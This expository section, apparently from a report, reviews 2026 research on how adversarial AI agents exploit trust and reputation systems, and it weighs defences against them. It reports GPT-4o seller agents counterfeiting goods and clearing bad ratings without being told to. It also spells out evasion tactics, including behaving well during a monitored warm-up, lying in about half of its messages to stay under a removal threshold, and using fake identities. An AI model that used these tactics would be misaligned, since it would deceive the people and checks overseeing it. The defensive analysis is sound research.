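The simplest manipulation is for an adversary to earn trust on easy or unimportant questions and betray it on an important one. The adversary can then rebuild its reputation and do it again.

A source with a bad record can also return under a new identity. South's estimate in the earlier ledger is 0.40, and a uniform prior gives a new source 0.50, so South's operator could raise the estimate by renaming the tool.

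An adversary can also pose as several independent sources. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), one agent with many identities can create a false consensus or give itself a good reputation. This can mislead any process that treats the number of agents as evidence. Undetected copying between websites has the same effect, but here the adversary intends it.

An adversary can also manipulate the evidence about sources in two ways. It can corrupt the feedback by praising its own source or falsely reporting errors by a competitor, or it can make an honest source look unreliable. *SYLVA* (2026), a design for a market in which agents buy each other's work, gives the example of a planning agent that deliberately sends bad instructions to a specialist, whose work then fails its checks. The feedback is accurate because the work was bad, but the specialist gets the blame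 for the planner's instructions.

Some of this manipulation already seems to be common. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, studied ERC-8004, a system of public registries where AI agents can register and clients can rate them. The study covered three of the blockchains it runs on, up to May 2026. The researchers classified 59% to 91% of the reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as part of coordinated groups of fake identities. Without those reviewers' feedback, 16% to 87% of the rated agents would have had no valid ratings. The median cost of creating or destroying a reputation was under six cents.

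The registry forbade owners from rating their own agents, but owners can largely get around this rule by creating another identity. The harm to users is unknown. Only 3% to 15% of registered agents had a valid registration file that listed a working service, so many of the ratings may never have influenced a real decision.

### Should trust fall quickly or slowly?

Suppose a source gives 20 right answers and then starts to lie. With a uniform prior and no forgetting, its estimated reliability starts at 21/22, or 0.95, and after n failures it is:

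21 / (22 + n)

The agent's estimate of the source's reliability is exactly 50% after 20 straight failures and falls below 50% after the 21st. An agent that relies on the source until that point would accept 21 wrong answers.

With a forgetting factor of 0.8, the 20 right answers count as only 4.9, and the estimate starts at 0.86. It falls to 0.51 after three failures and 0.43 after four, so the agent stops relying on the source much sooner. But one right answer then raises the estimate to 0.52.

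Another option is to give failures more weight than successes. *DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach against agents that behave well until a trigger makes them cause harm. The table includes a version in which each failure counts as ten failures.

| Rule | Failures needed to fall below 50% | Right answers needed to recover | Right answers needed after 20 more failures |
|---|---|---|---|
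| Equal counting | 21 | 2 | 22 |
| Forgetting factor of 0.8 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Each failure counts as ten | 3 | 11 | 211 |

Equal counting benefits a source that starts misleading the agent after a long good record. The source can also recover quickly at first, because it has only just fallen below 50%. Equal counting and forgetting differ after a long run of failures, when the source needs 22 right answers to recover under equal counting and four under forgetting.

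Forgetting therefore benefits a source that cheats repeatedly. If a source alternates between right and wrong answers, the agent's estimate of its reliability settles at 0.54 after each right answer and 0.46 after each wrong one. An agent that used the source only when the estimate was above 0.50 would reject every right answer and accept every wrong one. Forgetting also benefits a tool that someone has just repaired.

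Counting each failure as ten makes repeated cheating harder, since a source needs about ten right answers to make up for each wrong one. But it also penalizes honest sources that sometimes make mistakes. In the long run, a source that is right 90% of the time would have an estimate of 0.9/(0.9 + 10 × 0.1), or about 0.47, and the agent would stop using it.

Rules that reduce trust quickly after a failure also make it easier to discredit a competitor. To discredit a source with 20 right answers, an adversary would need to create 21 apparent failures if successes and failures count equally, four if the agent forgets older results, and three if each failure counts as ten. No single speed protects against both betrayal by a trusted source and false accusations, so the best speed depends on which is more likely and how well the agent can verify a reported failure.

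Li and colleagues report that DynaTrust blocked more than 86% of the harmful actions that the underlying model had not already refused. In their tests, programming agents received ordinary tasks mixed with occasional triggers for harmful behaviour. The result doesn't show how much the trust rule contributed, because the system also screens each instruction for signs of harm. A source that gives a wrong date for a bridge would show no such signs. DynaTrust limits the damage from false accusations by replacing a removed agent with a fresh copy in the same role.

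### How one stubborn agent can sway a group

An adversary can exploit trust more effectively when agents influence each other. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, modelled this with an equation from research on how people form opinions in groups. In each round, an agent updates its belief as follows:

new belief = γ × starting belief + (1 − γ) × [α × current belief + (1 − α) × weighted average of neighbours' beliefs]

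Here γ is the agent's attachment to its starting belief, and α is its resistance to changing its current one. The average uses the agent's trust weights for its neighbours.

Suppose all agents can talk to each other, with γ = 0.2 and α = 0.5. Every honest agent starts out certain of the right answer, while one attacker always insists on a wrong one. The honest agents end up assigning a probability of 9% to the wrong answer if the attacker's trust weight is 0.05, 29% if it is 0.2, and 50% if it is 0.5.

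Lowering the attacker's trust weight therefore helps only if the honest agents keep some attachment to their initial beliefs. If they keep none (γ = 0), the attacker eventually convinces them completely, however small its weight. Stronger attachment protects agents from an attacker but also makes them slower to accept a good correction.

In the experiments, agents discussed multiple-choice questions for ten rounds and reported a probability for each answer. Abedini and colleagues then fitted this equation to those reports; the agents did not use it themselves. It explained 85% to 98% of the variation, depending on the model and the set of questions. When fitted to only the first part of a discussion, it still predicted the last three rounds fairly well.

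The attack also succeeded more often when the attacker was the central agent through which all the others communicated (65% of the time) than when every agent could talk to every other (33%). An attack counted as successful against an honest agent if the agent started with the right answer and ended with a wrong one, on a question that all the honest agents would have answered correctly without the attacker.

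### Behaving well during the warm-up

Abedini and colleagues then tested a defence that adjusts the trust weights. For some questions with known answers, a central owner that the agents cannot influence checks only the answer each agent gives before hearing from the others. The owner then attaches a trust weight to each agent's messages and tells the recipients to base their decisions mainly on these weights.

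In one version, the agents answer ten warm-up questions, and each agent's trust weight is the square of its accuracy, so an agent that gets 80% right receives a weight of 0.64. The weights then stay fixed. In another version, the owner keeps updating the weights after the warm-up by checking a random 20% of the questions.

The researchers tested both versions against an attacker that answers correctly during the warm-up and then argues for wrong answers. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded, averaged over three network layouts and two question sets.

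| Model | No trust weights | Frozen weights, ordinary attacker | Frozen weights, attacker behaves well first | Updated weights, attacker behaves well first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 49% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

Frozen trust worked well against an attacker that lied from the start, but it was worse than having no trust weights against one that behaved well at first. That attack succeeded 61% to 95% of the time with four of the models and 46% of the time with MiniMax-M2.5.

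The instruction to rely on the weights probably contributed to this failure. An attacker with a perfect warm-up has a weight of 1, while four honest agents with 80% accuracy each have a combined weight of 2.56, so an agent that added up the weights would side with the honest agents if they agreed. GPT-OSS-120B's average of 95% means the attack must have succeeded more than 80% of the time even when all the agents could communicate with each other. The agents may have followed whichever agent had the highest weight.

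Continued updating reduced the damage for every model. Ministral and Qwen3 ended up safer than they were without trust weights. The other three models were still worse off, and GPT-5 mini's attack success rate of 35% was almost twice its original 19%. If the owner checks one question in five at random, it has a 20% chance of catching the attacker's first wrong answer, and on average the first one it catches will be the fifth.

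Skipping the warm-up might have been better for some models. When the owner gave every agent the same initial weight and relied only on random checks, an ordinary attacker succeeded 2% of the time with GPT-5 mini and 16% with MiniMax-M2.5. Without a warm-up, an attacker that behaves well only during that stage would gain no advantage. It could still earn trust during the main questions, but it would not know which answers the owner would check.

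Abedini and colleagues call their test a worst case because the attacker knew exactly when the warm-up took place. Their defence depends on an owner who already knows some of the answers, so an agent working alone would have to find another way to check its sources.

### Do agents exploit reputation rules on their own?

The attackers in those experiments followed instructions to mislead the others. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would exploit reputation rules when told only to maximise their profit. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. Buyers saw each seller's ratings but learned a product's true quality only after buying it.

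A seller made $4 on a high-quality product and $1 on an honestly described low-quality one. It made $6 by selling a low-quality product as high-quality, which the study calls counterfeiting. Sellers could also clear their ratings and start again.

In every round, the researchers asked each seller to choose between an exploitative and an honest response to each of five situations. These questions measured stated intent, and the sellers did not remember them afterwards.

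| Situation | Chose to exploit it | Limits of the question |
|---|---|---|
| This is the last round | 100% | Hypothetical in every round but the last |
| The seller has many bad reviews and can clear them | 63.4% | Told every seller that it had committed fraud, whether or not it had |
| Buyers don't know the seller yet | 43.4% | Asked in every round, including late ones |
| The seller can cut prices to gain a reputation | 23.2% | Sellers could not set prices in this market |
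| Ratings appear after a delay | 16.2% | Offered only two options, as did the other questions |

The sellers' behaviour was less extreme. On average, 26.2% of the products they listed were counterfeit, and they cleared their ratings 10.6 times per run, or about once per seller. These results show that the sellers deceived buyers without being instructed to, but not that they carried out their stated plans.

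What the sellers said and what they did differed most clearly in the last round. Every seller said it would switch to low-quality goods, and if all ten had done so fully, they could have listed 90 low-quality products. A related set of runs showed no sign of a mass switch at the end. The sellers produced 48 low-quality products in the first round and only 10 to 13 in each later round, including some that they described honestly.

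The market is also a weak test of whether agents build a reputation in order to exploit it, because buyers had so much money that they bought every product, whatever the seller's rating. A seller could make $54 per round by selling only counterfeits and $16 by selling only honest high-quality products, so the sellers cheated much less than a pure profit-maximiser would have. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones might plan more consistently.

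### Is it enough to check both messages and records?

An agent with a good record may still send untrustworthy messages later, so it seems sensible to check each message as well. *To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that does both. It looks for six problems in a message, such as factual errors and faulty logic, by using a model's attention patterns, which reflect how much weight the model gives to each part of its input. The system blocks messages that seem untrustworthy and records them for each agent. If more than 80% of an agent's messages over the last 20 queries were suspicious, the system removes the agent.

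He and colleagues argue that this also protects against agents that behave well at first, because the system checks every message and the record exposes an agent once its behavior changes. They did not test this claim, since the attackers in their experiments did not try to earn trust first, and they leave new attacks on the system to future work.

The argument about messages is reasonable because the check ignores the sender's record, so earlier good behaviour can't make a false message look better. In the main tests, the check detected 77% to 90% of malicious messages, with a false alarm rate of 7% to 10%. But a single missed message may be enough for an attack to succeed if the adversary waits for an important decision.

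He and colleagues write that an agent's record can expose even short bursts of malicious activity, but this argument is much weaker. If an agent sends one message per query, the system removes it only after 17 of its last 20 messages have looked suspicious. If it sent ten good messages and then ten bad ones, about half would normally look suspicious, which is too few for removal. An agent that lied in half its messages could probably stay in the system indefinitely.

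A lower threshold would catch such agents sooner but would also remove more honest ones. The system would detect betrayal better if it compared an agent's recent messages with its earlier ones, since a jump from 5% to 50% is suspicious even though 50% is below the threshold.

### Defences that don't depend on a good record

The strongest defence against a patient adversary is to check important answers regardless of the source's record. In the earlier example, a source with 20 right answers had almost an 8% chance of being an adversary. If an adversary would certainly lie on the next question, a perfect check is worthwhile whenever an error would be more than about 13 times as bad as having to run the check. An agent could accept South's date for a pub quiz but consult the archive before printing the date on a monument.

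ERC-8004's designers intended a similar approach, with client ratings for minor tasks and independent validation for important ones. But Xiong and colleagues found that nobody had deployed the validation registry on the three main blockchains by May 2026. Checks that depend on the stakes also fail if the agent can't tell which questions matter, or if an adversary spreads the damage over many small errors.

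A market can make cheating expensive by requiring a deposit. In Lei and colleagues' simulation, sellers could guarantee a product's quality by staking $8, and a buyer could challenge the guarantee for $1. A seller caught lying lost $2 on the sale instead of making $6. Counterfeit sales fell from 45.8 to 14.0 per run, although the guarantee made little difference when the researchers told sellers that competitors were cutting prices.

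The required deposit depends on how often cheating is caught. *SYLVA* proposes random checks on 5% to 10% of jobs. If random checks were the only way to catch a cheat, the deposit would have to be 10 to 20 times the gain from cheating once. Large deposits keep out honest newcomers with little money and give an adversary more to gain from framing a competitor.

Keeping trust separate by topic prevents a source from using a good record on easy questions to win trust on harder ones. The difficulty is that each topic then has less evidence. Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, studied systems that fill this gap by borrowing evidence from related skills. If an agent has n₁ results on the skill in question with an average score of s₁, and n₂ results on a related skill with an average of s₂, the estimate is:

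estimate = (n₁s₁ + β × n₂s₂) / (n₁ + β × n₂)

β sets how much the related skill counts. If the agent has no results on the skill in question, n₁ is zero, β and n₂ cancel out, and the estimate is just s₂. One success on an easy skill would give an adversary a perfect score of 1 on a difficult one, even if β were tiny. In one of Xia and Wang's tests, this attack raised the average loss from choosing the wrong agent from 0 to 0.94 on a scale of 0 to 1.

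Xia and Wang's best defence borrows evidence from other skills only if the agent has results on the skill itself. This limits the attack but doesn't stop it. With β = 0.1, an agent that failed its only attempt at the difficult skill but succeeded 100 times at the easy one would still have an estimate of 10/11, or 0.91, for the difficult skill.

A uniform prior would also make the attack harder. An adversary with no direct results would need 81 successes on the easy skill, instead of one, to look better than an honest agent with an estimate of 0.90. Separating topics completely would prevent an adversary from using trust earned on one topic in another, but it could still earn trust within a topic before betraying it.

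An agent can discourage sources from abandoning a bad record by limiting its initial trust in new identities. If newcomers start with α = 1 and β = 4 instead of a uniform prior, their initial estimate is 0.20, and they need four right answers to rise above 0.50. A source with an estimate of 0.40 would then lose trust by starting again. Honest newcomers are also at a disadvantage, because an agent will tend to ignore them until they have proved themselves. Xia and Wang note that researchers have proved that a broad class of reputation systems can't be fully protected against fake identities, so a realistic aim is to make such attacks harder.

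None of these defences works well if the adversary controls the feedback. Ratings should come from people or agents that actually used the source, and no single rater should be able to change a score by much. Random checks against answers the source cannot influence are better still. In Abedini and colleagues' defence, the agents also can't edit the trust weights. The reliability record that a single agent keeps needs similar protection, so software should write it from the results of checks, not from sources' claims about reliability.

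Even with protected feedback, an agent can blame the wrong source, such as a specialist that failed because it received bad instructions. To prevent this, the agent or its software has to keep the instructions with the result and check whether the instructions or the specialist caused the failure.

### Fixed trust is exploitable too

An agent that never changed its trust could not be manipulated through track records, but an adversary would instead target whatever the agent already trusts. The adversary could take over or imitate a well-known website, and the agent could not learn from the false answers that followed. Shopping sites that models already favour have a similar advantage.

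Trusting every source equally is not safe either. In Abedini and colleagues' experiments, a single attacker succeeded 9% to 49% of the time when agents used no trust weights. The frozen weights that performed so badly were also a form of fixed trust, because the agents could not revise them after the attacker changed its behaviour.

An agent that keeps updating its trust can at least limit repeated losses. If a source gave 20 right answers and then began to lie every time, it could mislead an agent that weights all past answers equally 21 times, or one that uses a forgetting factor of 0.8 four times. Both figures assume that the agent finds out about each error. An agent with fixed trust would keep believing the source until someone intervened. If the adversary needs only one lie to succeed, updating comes too late, and the agent has to check the answer before acting on it.
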